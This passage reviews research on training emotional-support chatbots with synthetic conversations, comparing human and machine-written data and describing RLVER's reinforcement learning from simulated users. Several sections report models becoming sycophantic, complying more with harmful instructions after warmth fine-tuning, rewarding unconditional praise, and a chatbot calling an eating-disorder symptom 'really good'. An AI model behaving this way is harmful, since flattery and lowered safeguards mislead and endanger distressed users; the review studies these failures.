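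Gemini judged the best trained versions of both small models better than GPT-4o, which had supplied their training data. The small models may have improved, or training may have exaggerated whatever features Gemini rates highly. No people rated any of these models' replies, which Xie and colleagues name as the study's main limitation. They also didn't train a model on the highly rated human replies alone, which would have shown how much the machine-written replies added.

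### Adding or substituting machine-written conversations

Researchers on three projects went further and had a language model write large amounts of new training data. In each project, they compared a model trained on the new data with one trained only on human conversations.

In *AUGESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) wanted to widen the range of topics in ESConv, whose most distinctive words include "covid", "pandemic" and "zoom". They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on only 100 ESConv conversations because they had found that more examples made it worse at new topics. They then gave the model opening posts from EmpatheticDialogues and from mental health forums on Reddit, and it wrote both sides of the rest of each conversation. They removed about half of the conversations for breaking rules on format, length or balance between the speakers. The remaining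 102,000 conversations make up the AugESC dataset.

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, took 87 conversations from ESConv, Reddit and other sources and corrected them by hand. ChatGPT used these as examples to write about 1,000 more, which then served as examples for the next round. The resulting collection, ExTES, has 11,177 conversations on 36 kinds of problem. Fewer than 10% of the generated conversations needed human correction, and OpenAI's fees for the whole collection were about $210.

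In *Synth-Empathy*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) generated single replies instead of conversations. A language model wrote more than 250,000 replies to contexts from EmpatheticDialogues. The researchers used the dataset's human replies as the standard of quality. They trained another model on the human replies, had it answer the same contexts, and kept a synthetic reply only if it was close enough in meaning to that model's answer. They then picked a varied subset of the remaining replies.

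| Dataset | How researchers used it | Amount added | Preferred the model with synthetic data | Preferred the model with human data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugESC | After training on ESConv | 102,000 conversations | 58% | 28% |
| ExTES | Instead of ESConv | 11,177 conversations | 51% | 21% |
| Synth-Empathy | Together with EmpatheticDialogues | 18,789 replies | 31% | 20% |

In all three comparisons, people preferred the model trained on synthetic text. For AugESC and ExTES, testers talked with the models. For Synth-Empathy, which used Qwen1.5 7B, evaluators judged written replies to 200 test contexts and rated nearly half of the pairs as ties.

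Better replies are unlikely to explain AugESC's success. When raters scored samples of both datasets from 0 to 3, ESConv scored higher on every measure of quality. It averaged 2.42 for the supporter's empathy, compared with 2.37 for the AugESC conversations that began with EmpatheticDialogues posts and 2.29 for those that began with Reddit posts. The gap was wider for coherence, at 2.42 against 2.19 and 2.24. Yet adding this slightly worse data made the chatbot better. The people testing the chatbot could bring up any problem they liked, so a wider range of topics probably helped, and the extra training may have too. The number and variety of human conversations seem to have limited this chatbot, a version of BlenderBot with 1.4 billion parameters, more than their quality did.

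Zheng, Sabour and colleagues found that BlenderBot missed signs that a user was in danger, whether it was trained on ESConv alone or on AugESC as well. For example, when a user with an eating disorder wrote that they vomited whenever they tried to eat, the model replied that their body was getting used to not eating and added, "That's really good".

ExTES is the only one of the three datasets to replace the human conversations. Fifty students talked with two versions of LLaMA 7B, one trained on ExTES and the other on ESConv. The ExTES version's largest leads were in giving suggestions (57% to 21%) and comforting (49% to 14%), and it was only slightly ahead in identifying the user's problem (27% to 20%). But ExTES has about ten times as many conversations as the version of ESConv used, and covers 36 kinds of problem against 5. Its messages are also longer, averaging 26 words against 18, and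 people who rate support often favour longer replies. Zheng, Liao and colleagues regard the result as evidence that the amount of data matters. The comparison would have been fairer with a third model trained on about 1,000 ExTES conversations.

Ratings of the data itself also show little difference in quality. Student annotators compared ExTES with the corrected human conversations that had served as examples. They rated the synthetic supporters slightly more helpful (2.61 against 2.48 out of 3) and slightly less understanding (2.52 against 2.64).

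Synth-Empathy offers a closer look at the balance between quality and quantity, because the researchers varied the strictness of their filter. They measured the results with CIDEr, a score for overlap with the human replies that gives more weight to unusual wording. With one of their prompts, these were the scores for Qwen1.5 7B:

| Minimum similarity to the human-trained model | Synthetic replies kept | CIDEr |
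|---|---|---|
| No synthetic replies | 0 | 22.04 |
| 50 | 64,020 | 20.36 |
| 55 | 37,043 | 21.55 |
| 60 | 18,789 | 26.96 |
| 65 | 8,227 | 25.53 |
| 70 | 3,041 | 25.34 |

Adding 64,020 loosely filtered replies gave the model a lower CIDEr score than human data alone, while adding 3,041 strictly filtered ones gave it a higher score, so more data isn't enough by itself. This pattern partly follows from the design, because the filter keeps replies that resemble human ones and CIDEr rewards that resemblance. The human preference of 31% to 20% is better evidence that the additions helped.

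Liang and colleagues also report a test of the filter, but the scores for training without quality selection are identical to those for training on human replies with no synthetic data. The test therefore seems to measure the value of adding filtered data, not the filter's contribution.

### Synthetic replies about trauma

Synthetic data does not always help. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) created TIDE, a dataset of 10,000 short exchanges in which an invented person with post-traumatic stress disorder describes a difficulty and a chatbot answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the replies, which were meant to recognise the emotion, present the distress as understandable and offer support. A clinical psychologist reviewed the material. The researchers then fine-tuned eight small models on TIDE, with roughly 0.5 to 5 billion parameters each.

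The researchers asked 116 people to rate the models' replies to six situations, including a panic attack, grief and substance use, from 1 to 5 for empathy. For each model and situation, they compared the average rating before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version scored higher in 22 of the 48 comparisons and lower in the other 26, about what chance would produce. Claude's own replies scored higher than the small models' replies in 72 of 96 comparisons.

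The abstract nevertheless concludes that fine-tuning generally improves perceived empathy. Fine-tuning did make the models' replies more similar to Claude's on automatic measures, but raters didn't consistently find them more empathetic. BN and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have learned to affirm constantly. They also noticed stock advice, such as "Have you considered joining a support group", which appeared more than ten times across the versions they tested.

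This result contrasts sharply with the win rates above 90% that Xie and colleagues obtained. The starting models and training data differed, the trauma study had no preference training, and people judged its replies, all of which may help explain the gap. But BN and colleagues screened their raters partly by how well they agreed with a language model's scores, which could have favoured Claude's replies. With only six situations, the study also can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

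### What warmth can cost

All these experiments tried to make a model more supportive, but few checked what else had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues, who did check, fine-tuned models on replies rewritten to be warmer. They found that the models made more factual errors and became more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with users when they should not have. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) puts the rise in sycophancy at 11 percentage points. Sycophancy is a serious fault when a user is in distress, because the chatbot may agree that their situation is hopeless.

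Cheung and Yang tested a related danger, that warm models become easier to talk into helping with something harmful. They fine-tuned four models separately on several collections, including EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, using 1,431 examples from each. They then counted how often the models complied with 300 harmful instructions.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
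|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| ESConv | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

Training on EmpatheticDialogues made three of the four models far more compliant. The fourth, Llama, already complied with almost everything. Training on ESConv raised compliance in two models and lowered it in the other two.

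Both collections consist of human conversations, so the use of human data cannot explain the difference. Listeners in EmpatheticDialogues hear a short story and respond kindly, and they almost never have a reason to refuse anything. ESConv's supporters ask more questions and offer other ways of seeing a problem, which may have preserved more of the models' caution. Other research has found that fine-tuning on many kinds of harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. This part of the study had no neutral collection for comparison, so some of the damage may be unrelated to empathy.

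The conversations with disagreeable users came from an existing collection, PersonaFuse, whose users are sceptical, blunt and hard to please. They give a model examples of an assistant staying friendly without giving way. To test this idea on matched material, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite one set of general chatbot conversations in several ways. When GPT-4o made only the assistant warmer, two of the four models became more compliant with harmful instructions than before training. Making only the users more disagreeable largely restored safety, but the models gained no warmth. When GPT-4o changed both sides, pairing difficult users with a warm assistant that calmed things down, all four models became safer and warmer than before training.

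This suggests that warmth doesn't have to make a model unsafe, although the models became slightly less accurate on a test of general knowledge. The researchers chose disagreeable users from among ten personality types by testing Llama on the same harmful instructions, so the results for the other three models are more convincing than Llama's.

Training on more emotional human replies can also make a chatbot's support worse. Almajed and ALdayel took two sets of 1,047 human replies from the data labelled with EPITOME, one with weak or strong emotional reactions and the other with none. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B on each set and checked the models' answers for misplaced positivity. After training on the emotional replies, 62.1% of Mistral's answers to mild concerns minimised the problem, as did 53.4% of Llama's answers to severe ones. Training on the unemotional replies produced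 more answers with no misplaced positivity, with 58.4% for Mistral on mild concerns and 54.2% for Llama on severe ones.

Each set has the same number of human replies, so this experiment comes closer than most of the others to changing only the kind of reply. Its measurement is much less reliable, because a classifier labelled the models' answers and its average precision against human labels was only 0.45, so many of the faults it reports are false alarms. The exact percentages are not very trustworthy, but the difference between the two sets could still be real if the classifier makes similar mistakes on both.

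If the effect is real, filtering by empathy scores is risky. A developer who used EPITOME to keep the replies with the most emotional warmth would select the kind that led these models to play down people's problems.

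## How synthetic conversations differ from human ones over a whole exchange

Most of the evidence in favour of machine-written support comes from people's ratings of single replies. But a conversation in ESConv has about 30 messages, and a supporter has to adapt as the seeker's mood changes. Several research groups have compared whole human and synthetic conversations, and in most of these comparisons the human ones look better than the ratings of single replies suggest.

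### Similar endings, different routes

Gong and colleagues compared ten collections of conversations. They used ESConv, the only one in which people wrote both sides without a script, as the human reference. Two others were partly human. AnnoMI contains performed sessions, and PsyDial combines messages from real counsellors with client messages that GPT-4o wrote, based on problems other people had posted publicly. PsyDial's makers also edited the counsellors' messages to hide identities and improve the flow.

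The other seven collections were synthetic. Gong and colleagues generated three of them, totaling 2,050 conversations. One model wrote both sides of some conversations, and two models took turns as seeker and supporter in others.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each message one of 38 emotion labels, and the researchers converted the seekers' labels into distress scores from 0 to 1. On 705 seeker messages from ESConv, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with two other models at a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers. The check also didn't cover the synthetic text or the Chinese collections, which a model had first translated into English.

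By these labels, 95% of ESConv conversations start with the seeker in a negative state and 67% end with the seeker in a positive one. Positive endings are more common in some synthetic collections, at 78% for CACTUS, 84% for SimPsyDial and 88% for PsyChain. Distress also follows a more uniform path in some synthetic conversations. When the researchers sorted the distress curves into five typical shapes, no shape covered more than 30% of ESConv, but 57% of PsyChain conversations showed the same steady decline from high distress. In one set of conversations between two models, 93% showed high distress that never resolved.

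Much of this follows from the instructions given to the models. The instructions for writing CACTUS included the healthier thought the client was supposed to reach. Towards the end, SimPsyDial's counsellor had to ask the client to summarise improvements. In the conversations between two models, the seeker had instructions to doubt suggestions and stay with painful emotions, and most seekers did so to the end.

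ESConv is an imperfect standard for judging these endings. Its makers selected conversations partly because distress had fallen, so ordinary peer support probably has fewer good endings. Gratitude also accounts for nearly 10% of the seekers' messages and counts as a positive state, although people often thank a stranger who has not helped much. AnnoMI's conversations are also between people, but only 28% of its sessions end positively, and in 64% the client has moderate distress that persists. Many of its clients came to discuss a habit and were not acutely upset. A collection's purpose can therefore make it differ from ESConv, whether its conversations are human or synthetic.

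### How much the supporter's move tells about the seeker

Gong and colleagues' main measure is how much the supporter's move tells about the seeker's next state, beyond what the seeker's current state already tells. They call this coupling. Let X be the seeker's current distress (low, medium or high), Z the supporter's strategy, and Y the seeker's distress in the next message. The measure is the conditional mutual information,

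I(Z; Y | X) = Σ p(x, z, y) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

where the sum runs over every combination of the three. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. If the supporter's move adds nothing to a prediction of the seeker's next state, the result is zero.

Suppose that seekers in high distress receive a question half the time and reassurance the other half. Their distress eases after 30% of the questions and 50% of the reassurances, or 40% of the moves overall. The four combinations contribute:

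- Question, distress eases: 0.15 × log₂(0.3 / 0.4) = −0.062
- Question, distress does not ease: 0.35 × log₂(0.7 / 0.6) = 0.078
- Reassurance, distress eases: 0.25 × log₂(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.080
- Reassurance, distress does not ease: 0.25 × log₂(0.5 / 0.6) = −0.066

The total is 0.030 bits. A difference of 20 percentage points between two moves therefore produces quite a small number.

The raw figure is too high for two reasons. In a limited sample, some moves will precede relief by chance. Also, if every conversation opens with questions and distress and closes with suggestions and relief, the moves will predict the seeker's state even if neither speaker pays attention to the other. To correct for both problems, the researchers shuffled the supporters' moves among points with the same level of current distress in the same fifth of the conversation. They then subtracted the average shuffled result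 from the raw figure.

They repeated the calculation using the emotion of the supporter's message instead of the strategy. In the table, "Baseline" means their first, less controlled runs.

| Collection | Who wrote it | Share of the two most common strategies | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotion coupling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 44% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | Human performers | 62% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
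| PsyDial | Real counsellors, model as client | 53% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | One model | 59% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | One model | 94% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | Two models | 67% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | Several cooperating models | 71% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Baseline | Two models | 78% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Dual Agent | Two models | 86% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Baseline | One model | 62% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
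| Zero-shot | One model | 68% | 0.014 | 0.007 |

In ESConv, no strategy accounts for more than 24% of supporter turns, and the top two together account for 44%. In every synthetic collection, two strategies make up most of the turns. (The paper elsewhere gives 35% for ESConv's top two, but the individual shares it reports for them add up to 44%.) Some of ESConv's variety comes from its peer supporters' self-disclosure, which synthetic counsellors, in a professional role, rarely use.

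Emotion coupling best separates synthetic conversations from human ones. It is significantly lower in all eight synthetic sets than in ESConv, but not in AnnoMI or PsyDial. PsyDial's score is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-4o had access to the counsellor's later messages when it wrote the client's.

Strategy coupling separates human from synthetic conversations less clearly. CACTUS matches ESConv and PsychEval comes close, while AnnoMI's human performers score lower than both synthetic datasets. Gong and colleagues attribute the two high synthetic scores to a single model writing both sides from a plan, which can settle that the client will accept a suggestion before it is made. That is plausible, but their own single-model conversations score only 0.009 and 0.014, so using one model for both sides is not enough to produce high coupling.

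Even ESConv's figure is small compared with the maximum of 1.58 bits for three distress levels. The supporter's strategy explains only 1.9% of the variation in how distress changes from one message to the next. A strategy label leaves out most of what a supporter writes, and labelling errors probably weaken the measured relationship further.

Coupling also does not show that a move caused the change. For example, a seeker may hint that they are ready to stop, and the supporter then wraps up and receives thanks. The supporter's move predicts the positive message but did not produce it. The correction for timing removes only part of this problem, since people can say goodbye at different points within the last fifth of a conversation.

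### What better prompts fixed

The synthetic conversations may have lacked these qualities only because nobody had asked for them. To test this, Gong and colleagues added instructions for each missing quality to the prompt for GPT-4o, which wrote both sides of each conversation. For each quality, they generated 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with the new instructions.

| Measure | Original prompt | With added instructions | ESConv |
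|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end positively | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Point at which distress first becomes low (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Later seeker messages that stay at low distress | 41% | 46% | 53% |
| Conversations with the most common shape | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Evenness of strategies (1 = all equally common) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
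| Emotion coupling (bits) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Average change in distress after a supporter's turn | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The added instructions made the overall course of the conversations more like ESConv. Recovery began later and lasted better, and the conversations followed more varied paths. But the instructions barely changed the responses from one turn to the next. In the worked example, 0.007 bits corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two moves, 0.013 bits to about 13 points, and ESConv's 0.039 bits to about 23 points.

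Results were similar with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None closed as much as 15% of the gap to ESConv in either kind of coupling or in relief after each turn, and strategy coupling fell slightly with two of them. Timing improved less consistently than with GPT-4o. With all three models, less of the recovery came in the final fifth of the conversation, but with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, the first moment of low distress moved further from ESConv's.

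A different prompt might still work. The coupling instructions asked the seeker to react to the warmth of the last message but did not ask the supporter to adapt. The prompt also kept a timetable that assigned messages 7 to 60 to exploration and 61 to 76 to closing. A model that follows this timetable has little freedom to let one message determine the next, so a prompt without the timetable would be a fairer test.

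### Clients who tell too much

Many of the differences may come from the seeker's side of the conversation. Qi and Inaba compared synthetic counselling dialogues with KokoroChat and AnnoMI, in which people play both roles. They divided each conversation into fifths and measured how much the seeker wrote in each. KokoroChat's seekers start with short messages, write longer ones as the session develops, and become brief again near the end. AnnoMI follows a similar pattern. Synthetic seekers usually write the most at the start and gradually less after that.

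A language model also labelled the function of each client message. The human clients gave many short answers and small signals that they were listening. The synthetic clients described things in more detail, disclosed more about themselves, expressed more positive emotion and asked for advice more often. Qi and Inaba conclude that synthetic clients are too cooperative. PsyDial is a useful check because it has real counsellors but synthetic clients. Its clients behave like the other synthetic ones.

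A chatbot trained on such conversations gets few examples of how to draw out someone who answers "I don't know". The counsellors in these collections can be repetitive too. In PsyDTCorpus, a Chinese collection, 67% of the counsellors' messages end with a question mark, often after a sentence of sympathy.

The clients in *KokoroChat* (Qi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) were also acting, and were told not to bring up real concerns. More than a third of the 480 participants were professionals. After each session, clients scored the counsellor out of 100 across 20 items, such as whether they felt heard. The average was 64, so even trained counsellors often left room for improvement.

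The client's total number of words correlated with this score more strongly than any other feature they examined, including the counsellor's total. A supporter can get a higher rating for a single reply by writing more. Over an hour, how much the client talks seems to matter more, although a client who already likes the counsellor may talk more. In *Beyond Reflection* (2026), Inaba had a language model label all 306,495 counsellor messages in KokoroChat and found that affirmation was associated with the quality of the counselling. In the conversations that Gong and colleagues generated, the models used affirmation in 44% to 50% of supporter turns, but distress fell after 36% to 39% of those affirmations, compared with 45% of affirmations in ESConv.

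Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Feel the Difference?* that synthetic clients differ from human clients more than synthetic counsellors differ from human counsellors. They collected 76 sessions from YouTube and Vimeo of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches clients to question unhelpful thoughts. They describe this collection, RealCBT, as authentic, but one of their search terms was "CBT role play" and the sessions average only 16 minutes, so some are probably demonstrations.

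One study compared 58 real counselling sessions with synthetic CACTUS sessions on the same kinds of problem, repeating the comparison with ten synthetic samples. It tracked emotion using a dictionary that scores words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, averaging the scores over every run of ten words. Real counsellors' language varied more in pleasantness and intensity than synthetic counsellors' language, and was less positive overall. After an emotional shift, synthetic clients' language returned to its usual level of pleasantness faster than human clients' language did.

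Wang and colleagues then measured how closely the emotional curves of different sessions matched. They found a correlation in pleasantness of only 0.01 between real and synthetic clients, and interpret this as a failure to reproduce real clients. However, real clients correlated with one another at only 0.02, so synthetic clients could not be expected to do much better. The correlation of 0.22 among synthetic clients is more informative because it suggests that synthetic sessions follow a common course, as single model replies follow a common template.

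This comparison also has weaknesses. CACTUS was written as text, while the other sessions were spoken, and hesitations and filler words affect averages taken over ten words. A dictionary also gives a word the same score in every context. Still, Wang and colleagues used a different method and different human sessions from Gong and colleagues, and both groups found less variety in the synthetic conversations.

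### Readers can prefer the synthetic version

Despite these differences, people who read whole conversations won't necessarily prefer the human ones. *SocialSim* (Chen, Cao et al., 2025) used GPT-4 to write 3,229 support conversations, called SSConv. Each seeker had a detailed profile based on a real request for help. Before each reply, the model described the seeker's situation, thoughts and likely behaviour, and then chose a strategy. Thirty trained workers rated 30 conversations from each of several collections on scales from 0 to 3.

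| Collection | Detail in the seeker's account | Understanding | Helpfulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSConv (synthetic) | 2.76 | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.57 |
| ExTES (synthetic) | 2.73 | 2.68 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| ESConv (human) | 2.48 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| AugESC (synthetic) | 2.04 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.82 |

SSConv and ExTES also scored higher than ESConv on safety and specificity. Readers even considered them more human-like than the human-written conversations. Conversations score higher on one of the criteria when seekers describe their problems in detail, but Qi and Inaba regard such detail as a fault in synthetic clients. Readers may also like a conversation that proceeds smoothly, and they have no obvious way to notice weak coupling in a single transcript.

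The comparison used only 30 conversations from each collection, and Chen and colleagues were testing their own dataset. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the other comparisons. Human conversations are more varied and in some respects more responsive, but nobody has shown that readers experience them as better support.

### Planning synthetic sessions from human ones

Some researchers now take the structure of a conversation from human sessions and have a model write the sentences. To build CounselTraj, Qi and Inaba selected 1,006 KokoroChat sessions that scored at least 80 and had at least 80 messages. A language model labelled what each message did, such as asking an open question, giving a short answer or showing hesitation. Another model compressed each session into a brief Chinese dialogue. Qi and Inaba then trained a planner to predict the full sequence of labels from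 the brief dialogue. Given an existing short synthetic dialogue, the planner proposes a label sequence for a full session, and a language model writes the session using the sequence as a loose guide.

In a test of the method on 600 short dialogues, two language models scored each version from 0 to 5 for completeness, the counsellor's skill and the client's engagement.

| Version | Average score |
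|---|---|
| Original short dialogue | 2.36 |
| Lengthened without a plan | 2.43 |
| Lengthened with a plan meant for another dialogue | 3.41 |
| Plan from a prompted model, no human examples | 3.61 |
| Plan from a prompted model, with three KokoroChat examples | 3.87 |
| Plan from the trained planner | 4.24 |

Any plan helped a lot, even one meant for a different conversation. Plans learned from human sessions scored about 0.6 points higher than plans the model made without examples. The judges may have rewarded length, because completeness was one of the criteria. A high score for engagement may again favour cooperative clients.

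Three psychology students who did not know the sources preferred the planned sessions to the original dialogues in 71% to 76% of judgements. They then compared 50 planned sessions with counselling dialogues of similar length from professional books. They preferred the planned sessions in 28% of these judgements and the book dialogues in 46%, and the rest were ties. The book dialogues were presumably selected and edited, so they represent good human practice more than average practice.

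In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) extracted a diagram from each of 76 transcripts of real therapy with six patients. Each diagram showed how the patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affected one another, such as fear of judgement leading to overthinking. A model then wrote new sessions with invented clients, guided by the diagram and by strategies from the original session. Four licensed clinicians ranked these sessions above CACTUS and two other synthetic collections on skill, authenticity and three other qualities. They didn't rank any human sessions, so the study can't show how much of the gap between synthetic and human sessions remains.

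Neither Gong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether more lifelike conversations train a better supporter. Qi and Inaba partly answered that question. They used CounselTraj to plan 10,964 sessions, had GPT-5.5 write them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on the result. Language models then scored the fine-tuned model and nine public Chinese counselling models from 1 to 5. On single replies, the fine-tuned model averaged 3.34, slightly ahead of the best rival, SoulChat2.0, at 3.24. Over whole sessions with simulated clients, its lead was much larger, at 4.70 to 3.82.

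The larger gain over whole sessions may mean that the plans taught the model how a session develops. But the lead over SoulChat2.0, which builds on the older and smaller Qwen2 7B, could also come from the newer base model or from GPT-5.5's writing. The main comparison includes no version of Qwen3.5 9B trained on the original short dialogues, or on long ones that GPT-5.5 wrote without a plan, so it is unknown how much the human patterns contributed.

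## Training on a simulated user's reactions instead of examples

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on fixed pairs train a model on replies that someone has already written. With reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores for replies it writes itself. That could free the model from the limits of human replies, but only if the scores aren't also based on human replies.

An early system, described in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), rewarded a model for matching the empathy level of the human listener's reply in EmpatheticDialogues. Classifiers trained on the EPITOME labels rated both replies for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. The reward was the product of the probabilities that the two replies had the same level on each of these three measures, so three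 probabilities of 0.9 gave a reward of 0.73. If the human listener had shown no empathy, the reward was highest when the model showed none either.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) scored a model by how a conversation turned out for a simulated user, a language model playing a person who seeks support. Their reward did not use a human reply.

### How RLVER works

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a testing system introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user from a written profile. It contains a persona (age, job, hobbies and way of speaking), a background story, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent and be listened to. The user may hint at the intention but must not reveal it.

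A language model also writes the profiles. It invents a persona from a few personality traits and three sentences of everyday conversation, then builds a story around a topic and one of eight hidden intentions. Each profile also lists which kinds of reply will raise or lower the simulated user's emotion score.

A training conversation then goes as follows:

1. The simulated user describes a problem. Its emotion score can range from 0 to 100.
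2. The model in training replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 analyses what the reply conveys, whether it suits the hidden intention and how this character would react. It then changes the score by up to 10 points in either direction.
4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the user's next message in a mood that fits the new score.
5. The conversation continues until the score reaches 100, falls too low or the turns run out.
6. The final score divided by 100 becomes the reward for the whole conversation.

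This example and its scores are invented. A user whose manager took credit for her report starts with a score of 50, and her hidden intention is to have someone listen. The model suggests complaining to the personnel department, and her score falls to 44. She writes that she can't think about that yet. The model drops the advice and asks what went through her mind in the meeting, which raises the score to 53. She describes hearing someone else read out her own sentences, and the model replies that this must have been humiliating. The score rises to 61, and if the conversation stops there, the reward is 0.61.

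The next step is to adjust the model, or policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues tried two algorithms. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model has four conversations from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the other three conversations score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.84. The mean of all four scores is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the example conversation has an advantage, A, of 0.30. The best conversation has an advantage of 1.45 and the worst has −1.25. Training makes the model's wording in the example and the best conversation more likely, and its wording in the worst less likely.

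Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs only one conversation per profile, because a second component learns to predict the expected reward and the advantage measures how far the result departs from that prediction. Both algorithms limit the size of each step. If ρ is a word's new probability divided by its old one, they maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, making a well-rewarded word more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit in that update.

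A single reward for a whole conversation doesn't distinguish the helpful replies from the unhelpful ones. In the example, GRPO would reinforce the premature advice along with the two better replies, and only comparisons across many conversations could correct this. A later method, *MICA* (2026), scores each turn by combining the immediate change in the user's state with later gains.

### What the training achieved

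Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, on 500 profiles and tested it on 100 new ones. The main result of this test, the Sentient Benchmark, is the average final emotion score. They also tested it on ordinary chat, mathematics (MATH500) and coding (LiveCodeBench). Two of the four trained versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply and received no reward if they left it out.

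| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Sentient Benchmark | Conversations reaching 100 | Conversations ending below 10 | Ordinary chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
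| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

Written reasoning added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. The researchers noticed that models without written reasoning tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". Mathematics scores fell by at most 2.6 points and coding scores rose slightly, so the training did little damage to other skills.

RLVER's best model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4) and GPT-4o (79.9) on the Sentient Benchmark, but in ordinary chat it scored 62.1, far below their 83.3 and 80.9. Those two models also received only a short general instruction, while RLVER trained its model with instructions to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them.

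Training with a more demanding simulated user did not produce a better model. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a simulated user that revealed less and responded well only to replies that addressed its hidden intention. Models trained on this user with PPO scored 66.4 with written reasoning and 19.8 without. A weak model may rarely get a good response from such a user and so have few successes to learn from.

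### The circularity objection

DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, with the same eight hidden intentions and profiles written in the same way. A model could therefore have learned what raises DeepSeek-V3's scores, which may differ from what comforts a person.

In 66 of the 500 training profiles, the user believes they did nothing wrong, and their hidden intention is to get the other person to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for what they did. In nearly a quarter of the training conversations, the model therefore earns reward for agreeing with or praising the user, whether or not the user deserves it. Praise became more frequent as training went on, while advice stayed rare. Training this way could make a model more sycophantic, but Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test for that.

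The emotion reward is called "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning steps. In mathematics, though, a reward is verifiable when a program can check the answer against a known solution, and no such solution exists for how a person should feel after a message.

There is limited evidence that the score measures something real. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with ratings of empathy in individual messages and with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understood a person feels in a relationship. *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, which tested 18 models, also reports that the score agrees with the simulated user's inner thoughts. But the simulator produces both the thoughts and the score, so their agreement shows only that the simulator is consistent. A stronger test would have people talk to the same models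 and check whether their rankings match the simulator's.

RLVER's own results address part of the objection. The test profiles were new, and the chat test used different hidden intentions. Longer replies alone don't explain the gains, since the GRPO version with written reasoning wrote less than the one without it for most of the training. The best model still scored 59.6 with the more demanding user, down from 79.2. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in all these tests.

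In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested RLVER with three other language models as judges and added two benchmarks not used in its training. EQ-Bench 3 uses role-play and transcript analysis, and EMPA scores how a simulated seeker's state changes over a conversation.

| Judge | Model | Sentient Benchmark | EQ-Bench 3 | EMPA |
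|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | RLVER | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | RLVER | 53.1 | 44.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 32.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | RLVER | 65.0 | 32.0 | 19.2 |

On the Sentient Benchmark, RLVER still scored 33 to 46 points higher than the untrained model, so it had not learned only DeepSeek-V3's preferences. But it scored about the same as the untrained model on EQ-Bench 3, and on EMPA it scored higher with only one of the judges. The training seems to have mainly taught the model to satisfy this kind of simulated user, with much less benefit on other tests.

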